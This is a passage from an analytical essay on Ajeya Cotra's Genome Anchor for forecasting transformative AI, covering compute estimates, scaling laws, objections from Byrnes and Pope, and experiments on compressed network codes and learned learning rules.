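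Engineers would need a very unusual design to achieve that saving. At 1e7 FLOP per parameter per second, the genome-sized model does about 10,000 times as much arithmetic with each parameter as the top of Cotra's range allows. If it made ten passes per second, each parameter would have to take part in more than half a million multiplications and additions per pass, far more than in an ordinary network.

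Some programs use a great deal of computation but have few learned parameters. Deep Blue, IBM's 1990s chess computer, searched enormous numbers of positions but learned only a limited set of values for judging them, such as how much a safe king is worth. People wrote the rest of the program. Some networks, such as Google's language model GShard, do little computation relative to their number of parameters because they use only a small fraction of them on each pass.

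### A small core of long experience

Cotra also considers a reading of the Genome Anchor in which the model is an ordinary network with 3e14 parameters that learns most of what it knows from short examples. The size of the genome would then indicate how many of its training examples have to be long.

Suppose the network needs 6.5e14 data points in total, of which 2.1e10 last five years and the rest last one second. Only one data point in 30,000 would last five years, but these would account for more than 99.9% of the computation. The average horizon would be about an hour and a half. This is within Cotra's medium range, so on this reading the Genome Anchor is a special case of the medium-horizon Neural Network anchor.

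The result depends on how many long examples the model needs, which is very uncertain. Some researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training compute, and that skills with longer horizons would then need little extra training. In that case, the effective horizon would be short. She also tried a simple model in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to a horizon ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 4.4 years if the share is 20%, and 15 minutes if it is 80%. The Genome Anchor replaces this arbitrary share with a number from biology, though Cotra doubted that the number deserved special treatment.

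### Testing the scaling law

In 2022, two years after Cotra's report, researchers at DeepMind changed the standard view of how much data language models need. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text. They found that the two should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times larger but was trained with about the same amount of computation.

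The table applies this rule, Cotra's and OpenAI's to both sizes of model.

| Rule for the number of data points | With 7.5e8 parameters | With 3e14 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020: 5,000 × P^0.74 | 1.9e10 | 2.6e14 |
| Cotra, 2020: 1,700 × P^0.8 | 2.1e10 | 6.5e14 |
| Chinchilla, 2022: 20 × P | 1.5e10 | 6e15 |

For the genome-sized model, the three rules give figures within about 40% of each other, even though OpenAI's was meant to avoid overfitting and DeepMind's Chinchilla rule to use compute efficiently. For the larger network, the highest figure is 23 times the lowest. The Chinchilla rule raises Cotra's Neural Network estimates about ninefold, so using it would widen the gap between those anchors and the Genome Anchor.

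The rules agree in the first column because researchers had already trained many models of about that size. Nobody had trained a network with 3e14 parameters, so the second column is a long extrapolation. Cotra gives this as one reason why her genome distribution is narrower than the others. A reader commenting on *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* interprets its argument as allowing an exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 1.6. If Cotra's data requirement for a model the size of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) is kept fixed, using either extreme changes the genome-sized model's requirement by less than a factor of two. The larger network's requirement falls about 450-fold with an exponent of 0.3 and rises about 17,000-fold with an exponent of 1.6.

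The Genome Anchor is less well supported than it looks, because the model it describes resembles existing language models only in its number of parameters. A language model gets feedback on every token, whereas the genome-sized model would get its most important feedback after years of subjective experience. The language experiments don't show that 29 such data points per parameter would be enough. The formula accounts for the greater length of each data point, but still assumes that the number needed follows the same law as for language models.

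The Chinchilla rule is also based on ordinary networks, where adding parameters increases the compute needed to process each example. Developers therefore have to choose between a larger model and more data, and twenty tokens per parameter is the ratio that reaches a given performance with the least compute. In the Genome Anchor, the model runs at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second however many parameters it has, so the best ratio could be quite different. The rule was also never meant to give the minimum amount of data needed to learn a particular skill.

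Cotra also worried that SGD might struggle to find a good solution when a small set of parameters controls a very large computation. It might take a less direct path, or need to run for much longer before the model performed well enough, and gradients might not be usable at all. She expected any of these problems to make data needs grow faster with the number of parameters than they do in present networks. If the model needed 1,000 data points per parameter instead of 29, for example, training would take about 35 times as much computation.

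## What the hypothesis leaves to training and what it takes as given

Human abilities come from two processes. Evolution adjusted the genome over hundreds of millions of years, and a brain that grows from that genome learns to talk, read and do a job within a few decades. The Genome Anchor assumes that a transformative model would need both. Training would run an outer loop that searches for a good learner, and each learner would run an inner loop in which it learns during its lifetime.

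### One turn of the outer loop

With the central values of Cotra's formula, developers would start with 750 million random parameters and a program that turns them into a model as active as a human brain. The model would then spend about five subjective years in a simulated world, or working on real problems at high speed. The parameters would stay fixed during this time, so the model would have to store what it learned in its changing internal state, as a person stores it in the connections between nerve cells. At the end, the developers would score the model. The training procedure would use the scores from many such lifetimes to adjust the parameters, and the next models would start with no memories.

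Training would span about 21 billion lifetimes, or 29 for each parameter. Each lifetime would take 1.6e24 FLOP, about 16 times the compute used to train AlphaStar.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes evolution in much the same way. The animals of one generation together perform many billions of learning steps, but the results are lost when they die. Only a slight change in how common different inherited traits are remains.

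Cotra suggests that training of this kind might have many copies of the model compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. The hope is to recreate an arms race that may have made our ancestors intelligent, in which people who were slightly better at winning allies or deceiving enemies had more children, which raised the standard for everyone else. OpenAI tried a very small version, in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek and, over many games, developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had taught them.

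The scheme could also work without rivals. A model could spend a few subjective years, which might take a few hours of real time, trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, and a person could then judge the result.

### What each anchor leaves to the outer loop

The Lifetime Anchor has no outer loop. It assumes that people have already designed a learner as good as a newborn child, so training consists of one lifetime of experience, with an allowance for inefficiency.

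At the other extreme, the Evolution Anchor leaves nearly everything to the outer loop. Cotra describes its starting point as something like a randomly connected network of a few dozen neurons. The search then has to find the brain's layout, its learning rules and the motives that direct its learning, with very little help from human designs.

Under the Genome Anchor, people design the equivalent of the embryo, which turns a short code into a large brain, and the outer loop finds the code. Epoch AI describes this as having the same structure as evolution, except that gradients make the search much more efficient.

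| Anchor | What people design | What the outer loop finds |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A complete learner, including whatever a newborn inherits | Nothing |
| Genome | A process that turns about 750 million numbers into a brain-sized learner, and the worlds it learns in | Those 750 million numbers |
| Neural Network, long horizon | A huge network of an ordinary kind, and tasks that last months or years | About 3e14 numbers, which can hold knowledge as well as a way of learning |
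| Evolution | A simulated world and a primitive nerve net | Almost the whole design of the learner |

The Genome Anchor relies on gradients and human design to make up for a large difference in experience. The Evolution Anchor has 1e21 animals living for 1e16 seconds, or 1e37 animal-seconds. The Genome Anchor's 21 billion lifetimes add up to about 3e18 subjective seconds, so its outer loop has to succeed with about three billion billion times less experience than evolution had.

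The reduction in computation is much smaller, a factor of about three million, because the model runs at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second throughout, whereas the average animal in the Evolution Anchor performs only 1e4.

### Why efficient learning might need an outer loop

All this computation is worth doing only if people can't design an equally good learner themselves. Cotra doubts that they can do so soon, and she thinks a transformative model would need to learn that well. A model that took over jobs or did original research would meet problems that its training data didn't fully cover, so it would have to learn as quickly as a person does. In research, it would also have to work with little help, because human researchers couldn't keep up with it.

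SGD is a poor model of this kind of learning. People generally train for a few years to play Dota 2 professionally, whereas OpenAI's system played for 7,000 subjective years. Cotra suggests that people learn faster because they can reason about what a piece of information means and change their minds accordingly, while SGD applies the same simple rule to every example.

She thinks natural selection produced this ability, because many animals can learn things their ancestors never needed to know. Dogs learn over months to guide blind people or find drugs, and circus animals learn their acts in weeks or months. Bees, mice and octopuses can also learn new tricks. Evolution could have improved learning through the brain's architecture, its systems for motivation and attention, its development during childhood, and the rules by which synapses change.

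If so, the obvious way to get a similar learner is to imitate the process, with SGD as the outer loop. This is called meta-learning, and it had achieved only limited success by 2020. Cotra thought this might be because the models were too small and the horizons too short.

The animal evidence is good evidence that learning ability evolved, but much weaker evidence of how hard that ability is to find. Evolution was also selecting for camouflage, strong bones and resistance to disease, so the time it took is a poor measure of how difficult any one trait was to find. Octopuses and crows are very distantly related and evolved their large brains separately, which could mean that good learning rules are fairly easy to discover. If so, engineers might not need to repeat much of the search.

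### What has to be true for the estimate to hold

The hypothesis first requires an architecture in which 750 million parameters are enough. Cotra's estimates are for 2020 methods, so researchers would need to design this architecture within about two to five years of trying. They could work out how DNA guides the growth of a brain and copy it, or find a substitute that works equally well even if they don't understand the biology.

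Either would be a long step from machine learning towards ordinary programming. A standard network has so many adjustable parameters that its designers need to know very little about how a brain works. If training adjusts a million times fewer numbers, the designers have to get much more of the structure right in advance.

The hypothesis also requires gradients to work far better than mutation and selection. Their potential advantage is very large, because selection acts on little more than one number from an animal's whole life, its count of surviving offspring, which depends partly on luck. A gradient contains a separate slope for every parameter, so if performance changes smoothly with the parameters, one calculation can find how to adjust all 750 million at once to improve it.

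However, such a calculation is difficult when the inner loop is long. At ten steps per subjective second, a five-year life has about 1.6 billion steps, and an exact gradient has to trace the effect of each parameter through all of them. Over long chains of steps, gradients often shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large. Developers could instead estimate the gradient by comparing the final scores of models that behaved slightly differently, but then each lifetime again provides little more than one number. The advantage over evolution is therefore least certain when the inner loop is long, as the Genome Anchor assumes.

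If each lifetime ended in a pass or fail, 21 billion lifetimes would provide at most 21 billion bits of information, and the genome contains about 6 billion. If only one exact genome would work, training would have to extract information from those results at almost a third of the theoretical maximum rate, and no known method comes close to that. The real requirement is less strict, because many different genomes produce capable people and a score can contain more than one bit. Even so, training would need either considerably richer feedback than one pass or fail per lifetime, or more lifetimes.

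The hypothesis also assumes that developers can provide suitable worlds for the model to learn in without much extra computation. The formula for training compute leaves out the environment, which is safe if the environment is text, because text takes almost no computation to supply. It may also be safe for simulated worlds. Game engines in 2020 used about as much computation as the agents that played the games, and those agents were far smaller than a brain. A world for the genome-sized model could use 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, as much as the model itself, and would still only double the total.

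Deciding what the worlds should contain is a harder problem. If every lifetime posed the same challenges, the outer loop could store the solutions in the parameters, and the model would have inborn habits instead of an ability to learn. The challenges would have to vary enough for learning to help, and some would have to reward years of learning. People could supply only a tiny part of this experience, because the model would have to go through its lifetimes much faster than people do.

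The estimate also assumes feedback about once a generation, but developers have several possible ways around that. For example, they might not have to run the model for the whole period. If the model acted only at the start and the consequences took years to appear, the simulation could continue without it. Cotra expects simulating the world to take much less compute than running the model.

Skills learned over short periods may also extend to longer ones. Cotra gives the example of arithmetic, where a large enough model trained on sums of increasing length would probably learn rules that work for any length. People can plan for periods much longer than a generation, which suggests that an outer loop can produce a planner with a longer horizon than its own.

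Finally, the formula assumes 1e16 FLOP per subjective second for every lifetime. Most of our ancestors had much smaller brains, and evolution could work out much of how to learn before brains became large. Developers might likewise do much of this work with small models. If 99% of the lifetimes used models that needed a hundredth of the compute per subjective second, the total would fall about fiftyfold. The Genome Anchor does not account for this, though it is uncertain whether lessons from small learners would carry over to large ones.

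### The genome as a set of hyperparameters

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also studies the brain, objected to the whole comparison in the comments on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's 2020 post on the forum LessWrong. He thought the Genome Anchor would make sense if people learned nothing during their lives, because the genome would then have to supply everything an adult brain does. Since people do learn, he thought genome size was the wrong guide to the size of a trained model.

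Byrnes compares the genome instead with hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training starts, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Together with the code for the architecture and the learning rule, they determine how a network learns. Synapses then correspond to the network's trained parameters, and a human lifetime to a complete training run. In both cases, a few settings shape one very long run, and almost all the information enters during that run.

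In Cotra's comparison, by contrast, a lifetime corresponds to a single training example. Byrnes thought this confused short tests with long periods of learning. He also thought it confused SGD's adjustment of parameters with the choices of designers who understand what each setting does.

In his view, AI researchers act as the outer loop, the equivalent of evolution, by trying out different designs. He guessed that they would need 10 to 100 full runs to find good settings, though he had no particular basis for the number. He suggested improving the estimate by looking at how much large projects experiment with their hyperparameters. His impression was that they do very little of this at full scale. He believed OpenAI had trained the largest version of GPT-3 only once, after choosing the settings from smaller experiments.

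### The effect on cost and on timelines

Multiplying the Lifetime Anchor's 1e28 FLOP by 10 to 100 gives 1e29 to 1e30, which is 3,000 to 30,000 times less than the Genome Anchor's 3e33. The result depends heavily on the allowance for inefficient learning. Without it, the starting figure is the raw 1e24 for a human lifetime, and the result is 1e25 to 1e26, only 4 to 40 times the computation used for Google's PaLM.

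One reader welcomed Byrnes's comparison and asked how it would change the forecast, but Byrnes had no estimate of how the dates would shift. The reader also thought it would help to know when researchers can tune a learner with shortcuts and when they would need an enormous automatic search. Another commenter estimated by eye from Cotra's charts that, if everything else stayed the same, there would be about a 50% chance of a transformative model by 2035, whereas Cotra's own median was about 2050.

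A rough calculation supports a shift of that size. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, says in a summary under *Draft report on AI timelines* that her spending trend starts at $1 billion for a single run in 2025. With that starting point and 1e17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, her trends for spending, computing prices and algorithms make 1e29 to 1e30 FLOP affordable between about 2030 and 2032. A median of 2035 is somewhat later, as one would expect if some probability stayed on possibilities that require more compute.

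Even this may overstate the compute that Byrnes's proposal requires. According to Shah's summary, Cotra thought that whole projects cost 10 to 100 times as much as their final training run, and expected this ratio to fall to between 2 and 10. Her estimates of training compute cover only the final run. The 10 to 100 runs in Byrnes's guess are mostly experiments to find good settings, so her forecast already accounts for at least some of them separately from training compute. If one counts only the final run, his comparison becomes the Lifetime Anchor again and faces the same main objection, that existing methods need far more experience than a person does.

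### What the genome could specify

One reason to side with Byrnes is that a genome can more easily wire up nerve cells whose positions are predictable. Cells in the retina are in much the same place in everyone, so a genome can connect them to a reward circuit. It can't easily do this for an idea such as a promotion at work, because each brain learns the idea at a different time and may store it in different cells. So the genome probably specifies fairly simple things, such as the brain's overall layout, its learning rules and some built-in reactions, and we learn complicated ideas from experience.

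Simple parts can together contain a lot of information. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, which specify what a network should improve at. It argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but barely explored training signals. The brain probably has many specialised training signals that evolved to teach different parts of the cortex what an animal in its niche needs to know.

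If that is right, Byrnes's hyperparameters would include a long list of innate goals and rewards as well as a few settings for the learning rule. Engineers might work out this list from neuroscience, or they might need an outer loop to find it. That loop could have far fewer than 750 million parameters to adjust, since people would already have supplied the rest. Byrnes placed the truth between a view that ignores learning and one that ignores instincts, but much closer to the second.

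In a later post, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argued that an automatic outer-loop search was unlikely to do the hard work of inventing the learning algorithm and leave people with no idea how the result learns. In that scenario, they might not even realise that it contained a system for learning from rewards. He thought such a search might well help with details. Evolution did invent the brain's algorithm from scratch, and under the Genome Anchor, training would do most of the same job within an architecture that people provide.

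### The case for treating DNA as trained parameters

Cotra's comparison accounts for what people learn during their lives by including this learning in the inner loop. Each of the 21 billion training examples is a whole period of learning, and the formula counts its computation. The finished model would start as a capable beginner and would still have to gain its own experience. Even a 32-year education at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would add only 1e25 FLOP, which is negligible next to 3e33.

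A stronger reply to Byrnes is that his 10 to 100 runs might be enough to tune a learning algorithm that people already have, but this number doesn't indicate how long people will take to invent one. The code for a neural network can be very short, yet researchers had worked with SGD for decades without making it learn nearly as efficiently as a person. Even the 8.2% of human DNA that seems to be functional is about 64 million bytes. If a large part of that is finely adjusted rules for learning, people are unlikely to find suitable values in a hundred attempts unless they understand what the rules do.

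Seen this way, the Genome Anchor is an estimate of how much computation it would take to make up for missing understanding. Byrnes's figure is much lower because he expects people to supply the understanding. Both figures could be right at different times, if computation was the only way to get an efficient learner in 2020 and people can later design one with far less of it. Cotra's figure applies to the methods of 2020 plus a few years of extra work, which favours her comparison on this point. But she also needs researchers to invent a genome-like architecture in those years, which may take just as much understanding.

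A network can also learn without changing its trained parameters, by storing new information in an internal memory and using it later. The brain may do something similar over short periods. According to one theory of sleep, the brain transfers the day's experiences into its synapses at night, which would mean that daytime learning depends less on changing synapses. If so, some human learning resembles the inner loop in Cotra's scheme more than it resembles SGD.

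The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, about 100,000 to a million times the number of parameters in the Genome Anchor. If the model's internal state did the job of the synapses, it would have to hold vastly more information than the parameters, but networks with an internal memory usually have more parameters than memory. Byrnes raised this problem when he considered whether Cotra might have such a network in mind. A network that grew from a small code and could then rewrite its own connections would solve it, but the estimate already assumes that unusual architecture.

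### Pretraining as a stand-in for evolution

Pope makes a different objection to comparisons between evolution and AI training. He was arguing against a "sharp left turn", a predicted sudden leap in AI capabilities like the one that set humans apart from other animals. Developers keep adjusting the same parameters throughout training, so what a model learned at one step is still there at the next. To mimic evolution, they would have to let a model learn from scratch for billions of steps, make one adjustment to the outer loop and then delete the model.

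In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, another version of his essay, he adds that a brain's learning is probably better than evolution at gathering information per step. Culture lets humans keep some of this information, which would otherwise be lost at death. He estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned became a permanent part of culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

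This suggests that the Genome Anchor's training procedure would be extremely wasteful, because it would discard what the model learned in each of 21 billion lifetimes. People have already written down much of what they learned in their own lifetimes, and developers can train a model on that record instead.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a third comparison of this kind in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of human text, as a crude but practical stand-in for evolution. In his view, pretraining provides the starting point that evolution gives an animal, and later training for particular kinds of work can build on it.

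| In biology | Cotra's Genome Anchor | Byrnes | Pretraining as evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | The training run | Research and experiments by people | Pretraining on human text |
| Genome | The trained parameters | Hyperparameters and learning code | The parameters after pretraining |
| One lifetime | One training example | One training run | Later training and use |
| Synapses | The model's internal state | The trained parameters | Later changes to the parameters, and the model's memory of the current text |

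Pretraining needs far less experience than the outer loop of the Genome Anchor. Cotra equates the 300 billion tokens in GPT-3's training with about 3,000 subjective years of reading. The Genome Anchor requires about 1e11 subjective years, roughly 30 million times as much. They differ mainly because a language model gets feedback on every token, and the people who wrote the text had already done the slow learning behind it.

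Under this comparison, genome size is a poor guide to parameter count. In humans, evolution produces a genome of only 750 million bytes, and a lifetime of experience then shapes more than 1e14 synapses. Language models reverse these proportions, since pretraining sets hundreds of billions of parameters and the later stages usually make smaller changes to them. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, over 200 times the number in the Genome Anchor, and many of them help to store facts that humans don't inherit.

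If pretraining is the right counterpart of evolution, the number of parameters should come from experience with ordinary networks, as it does in the Neural Network anchors. Pretraining's frequent feedback also suggests a short horizon. Cotra's median for a short horizon is 1e31 FLOP, about 300 times less than for the Genome Anchor.

A much smaller model might be enough if developers could keep the ability to learn and leave out most of the facts. Such a model would be closer to what evolution passes on, but there is no obvious way to separate the ability from the facts in pretraining. Predicting text rewards a model for knowing the capital of France as well as for working out an unfamiliar argument, and the same parameters may contribute to both.

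Language models can learn within the text they are reading, so they already have a form of inner loop. They lose what they learn this way when the text ends. At the reading speed assumed in Cotra's conversion, a million-token text lasts about four subjective days. The Genome Anchor's lifetimes are more than 400 times as long, and feedback would come only at the end of each lifetime.

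## Experiments in which few parameters specify a large learning network

The genome anchor requires a short trained code that produces a far larger network, which must then learn. Each trained parameter would control between 100,000 and a million values that change as the network learns. Researchers have built several small systems with this kind of structure, but most test either how short the code can be or how well a network learns during its lifetime, not both.

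### Short codes for large networks

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates that the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Naming one of the brain's 1e11 neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 1e14 connections would take 3.7e15 bits. The genome can hold about 6e9 bits, roughly 600,000 times too few. Only very simple animals have genomes that could hold a complete wiring table, such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons.

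Larger animals must therefore inherit rules for wiring. A short rule can wire a network of any size. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces an endless grid. Finding short rules whose networks do something useful is harder. Evolution evidently produced some, because deer mice raised by foster mothers of a different species still dig the burrows typical of their own.

Zador suspects that a short code is an advantage because it has no room for details that matter only in particular circumstances. He points out that genomes can be much longer than ours. The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as long. By Cotra's conversion, a lungfish would need about 3e10 parameters.

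Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with two artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. The larger network does a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The smaller one represents the genome. It takes the ten-digit binary labels of two neurons in the larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it once for every pair of neurons sets all the connection strengths in the larger network.

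The team trained the large network briefly on its task, trained the small network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths, and then restarted the large network from the small one's imperfect copy. After the team had repeated this cycle 500 times, the small network could generate connection strengths that worked well without further training.

For handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 parameters, 322 times as many as the small network's 1,973. The generated network recognised 94% of digits without training, compared with 98% for a network with ordinary training and 10% for guessing. When the small network had only 613 parameters, the generated network still recognised 79%. When the team shuffled the generated connections, accuracy fell to chance, so the small network had specified where each connection belonged and not just a sensible range of strengths.

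Colour photographs were harder to compress. At 92-fold compression, a network with 1.4 million weights scored 76% before learning, compared with 89% after ordinary training. The highest compression was for the video game BeamRider, where a 3.3-million-parameter network specified by a code about 3,570 times smaller played almost as well as the trained original. The Genome Anchor would need a compression ratio roughly 40 to 400 times higher than that.

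Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the method could in principle reach such ratios. The smallest possible code grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, because the labels need only enough digits to tell the neurons apart. A brain-sized network would need labels of 37 digits instead of ten. But this is the minimum for distinguishing neurons, and a code that makes them do something useful might need to be much longer.

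These experiments test the size of the code but provide little evidence about learning within a lifetime. The generated networks began with higher scores, then improved along the same curve as networks that started from random values. Shuvaev and colleagues selected the code for the large network's ability before training, and the network then learned by ordinary gradient descent. The Genome Anchor instead requires a code that produces an unusually good learner.

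The short code didn't reduce the amount of training data either. Each of the 500 rounds used 10,000 images, or 5 million in total, whereas ordinary training took about 20 passes through 60,000 images, or 1.2 million. Under Cotra's formula, a network with 322 times fewer parameters would need about 100 times less data. This is not a fair test of her formula, since nobody was trying to save data and all 636,010 parameters were learning in every round. But it does show that a task with a very short solution can still take a lot of data to solve.

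Transfer, the use of what a network learned on one task to speed up learning on another, had mixed results. A code from handwritten digits made learning to recognise clothing slightly slower than starting from scratch. A code from the colour photographs cut training on pictures of house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying every trained weight from the photograph network worked equally well but required transferring 92 times as many numbers.

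In a few cases the compressed version did better than the full copy. When the team transferred only the network's first layer, the generated weights reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes, while the copied weights took 4.8. A simulated cheetah gave a similar result when the team made gravity 50% stronger. Without compression, the cheetah had often learned odd ways to move, such as gliding on its back, and had to unlearn them. The compressed version ran normally and adapted sooner. This somewhat supports Zador's suspicion, although the compression here was only fivefold.

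Later work has varied the generator. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the code gives a range of likely strengths for each connection instead of a fixed value. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, used a small generator to wire a network with an internal memory. They trained the generator directly by passing gradients back through the larger network, so they didn't have to train the connections separately first.

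Their network reads a stream of zeros and ones and answers questions about the most recent digits, such as whether they contain an odd number of ones. For each extra digit it has to remember, it gains another module, a copy of the same group of 20 to 80 neurons. The generator supplies only the links between modules. When Hamidi and colleagues trained these links directly, the number of parameters grew in proportion to the number of modules, but with the generator it stayed nearly constant.

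The largest networks, which remember up to 40 digits, have about 240,000 weights in their links. Based on the published design, the generator has roughly 3,000 parameters, or one for about every 80 weights. The task suits a generator well because remembering one more digit mostly means repeating the same operation, and the links it produced were very similar from one module to the next. The brain may have some of this regularity too. Neuroscientists have long speculated that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit.

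### Learned learning rules

In all these experiments, people supplied the large network's learning rule, but other researchers have trained the rule itself. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) lists attempts going back to 2010, including some in which a small network encodes how connections should change with experience. The clearest test of the Genome Anchor's structure is *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020), which trained a rule that uses no gradients during the learner's lifetime.

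Kirsch and Schmidhuber's work bears directly on Byrnes's doubt that a network's internal memory could hold far more than its parameters. He was right about ordinary recurrent networks, which feed their own state back into themselves. A network with 1,000 neurons has up to a million weights connecting them, but a state of only about 1,000 numbers. Kirsch and Schmidhuber consider this a flaw for meta-learning, because a network with so many weights and so little memory tends to memorise solutions to its training tasks instead of learning how to learn.

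They reversed the proportions by sharing parameters. They replaced each weight in a simple network with a tiny recurrent network that has its own memory. All the tiny networks have the same parameters, but their memories differ because each receives different signals from its neighbours. Some signals travel forward from the image to the answer, and others carry the error back. The whole system has about 2,400 parameters and 257,200 numbers in memory, or about 107 numbers per parameter.

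In the outer loop, Kirsch and Schmidhuber adjusted the 2,400 parameters so that the system would learn to recognise handwritten digits within 500 examples. Each lifetime began with random memories, and the system processed one image at a time, output an answer and received the error. The finished rule learned considerably faster than gradient descent did on the same images, also presented one at a time.

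The rule was also fairly general. It could learn to recognise clothing without any adjustment, whereas an ordinary recurrent network with the same training did badly. It worked on images of different sizes and on two artificial tasks unrelated to its training. When the researchers showed it 20 digits in pairs, it nearly always identified the second digit of a pair correctly after getting the first one wrong.

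This experiment tests both the size of the code and learning within a lifetime, on a very small scale. At one image a second, its lifetimes would last about eight minutes. The rule tended to stop improving too early, and it performed worse than gradient descent when gradient descent had plenty of data and could process it in batches. Running each tiny network also takes far more arithmetic than multiplying by a single weight.

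The same 2,400 parameters could run a much larger network, which would raise the ratio without any more training. Gradient descent has an even higher ratio because its code is a few lines long regardless of the network's size. A ratio of a million to one is therefore easy to reach. But nobody has shown that a longer code, with hundreds of millions of trained numbers, would make a large network learn much better than a short code does.

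DeepMind has worked on learned rules at a much larger scale. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked whether an automatic search could replace basic ideas in reinforcement learning that people had developed over many years. Kirsch and Schmidhuber cite the paper among several methods whose rules carried over from toy problems to harder ones such as Atari video games.

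Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe its successor, DiscoRL, in *disco rl*. Each agent in DiscoRL is a neural network that plays a game and adjusts its own parameters by gradient descent. A separate meta-network outputs the targets that every agent learns to match. The meta-network starts with random values, so at first the agents learn nothing useful. The system then estimates how a change to the meta-network would have improved the agents' results, and makes that change. The agents also make predictions with no predefined meaning, which lets the system discover quantities worth predicting.

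Disco57, a rule produced by training on 57 Atari games, worked without further adjustment on two other collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. Adding those collections to the training games produced Disco103, which the team tested on three other games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on a number of benchmarks, and that more varied training games gave better rules. Both rules were trained on the Atari games, so the results on unfamiliar games are better evidence that the rules are general than the Atari results are.

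DiscoRL is good evidence that an outer loop can improve learning within a lifetime. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the code, because people still design each agent's architecture and gradient descent still adjusts its parameters. The rule also worked for agents with far more parameters than the ones it was trained on, so the ratio of learned numbers to code depends on the agent.

The search for Disco103 used 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips for 60 hours, according to *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller project that follows the same procedure. Each core can perform at most about 6e13 FLOP per second, so the search took less than 3e22 FLOP. The Genome Anchor's estimate is about 100 billion times higher.

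DiscoRL's lifetimes lasted from 20 million to 200 million steps. If each step is four frames of a game that runs at 60 frames per second, as is usual in Atari experiments, a lifetime is between two weeks and five months of continuous play. Five months happens to be about the horizon that would reproduce Cotra's reported median. But Disco57 reached its best rule after 34.2 billion steps, enough for at most 1,700 lifetimes, whereas the Genome Anchor calls for 21 billion lifetimes. DiscoRL needed far fewer because it adjusted the rule repeatedly during each lifetime, in games that give frequent rewards.

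Follow-up work has moved towards cheaper experiments. *GREMLIN* trains rules in randomly generated environments, with lifetimes of 100,000 to a million steps and about 1/150 as much experience as Disco57 had. The researchers chose short lifetimes mainly to save money and did not check that their agents had finished learning. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) searches over complete learning rules written as programs, with the agent's architecture fixed. Language models help produce the candidate rules, which brings some human knowledge into the outer loop.

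### Using the same parameters many times

The Genome Anchor also assumes about 1e7 FLOP per parameter in each subjective second, far more than ordinary networks perform. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced one small network that does an unusual amount of computation, the Tiny Recursive Model. It has 7 million parameters in two layers and solves puzzles by applying those layers repeatedly.

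The model keeps a proposed answer and a set of working notes. It updates the notes six times, then uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this cycle three times in each of up to 16 rounds, so it can use the same small network up to 336 times on one puzzle. Repeating the network more times worked better than adding layers to it. After training on only 1,000 examples, the two-layer version solved 87.4% of very hard Sudoku puzzles, while a four-layer version with a similar amount of computation solved 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network overfitted the examples, but has no theory to explain the result.

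The model scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from two or three examples, and 7.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vastly larger language model, scored 37.0% and 4.9%, but a version of Grok 4 scored 66.7% and 16.0%. Large models have since scored much higher.

The figure of 7 million parameters is also misleading for the ARC puzzles. The training data included about 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, with changed colours or orientations, and each version had its own learned label of 512 numbers. For the 960 puzzles used in the ARC-AGI-1 training, these labels add about 490 million trained numbers outside the network. The Sudoku result doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that a very small network can do difficult reasoning.

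For a puzzle on the largest, 900-cell grid, each parameter is used in about 6e5 FLOP. If a person would need a minute for it, the model performs about 1e4 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. This is ten times the top of Cotra's range for ordinary networks and a thousandth of what the Genome Anchor assumes. Counting all 1,000 altered versions, whose answers the model puts to a vote, would raise the figure to the Genome Anchor's, but those are separate attempts and not one long calculation.

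The Tiny Recursive Model shows that gradient descent can train a small network that reuses its parameters hundreds of times, which Cotra had worried might be difficult. It does not test whether a short code can specify a large network, because its answer and notes contain at most about 900,000 numbers, fewer than its parameters. It also does not test learning within a lifetime, because it discards the answer and notes after each puzzle. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) continues the work on such models.

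| System | Trained parameters | Numbers they generate or control | Ratio | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
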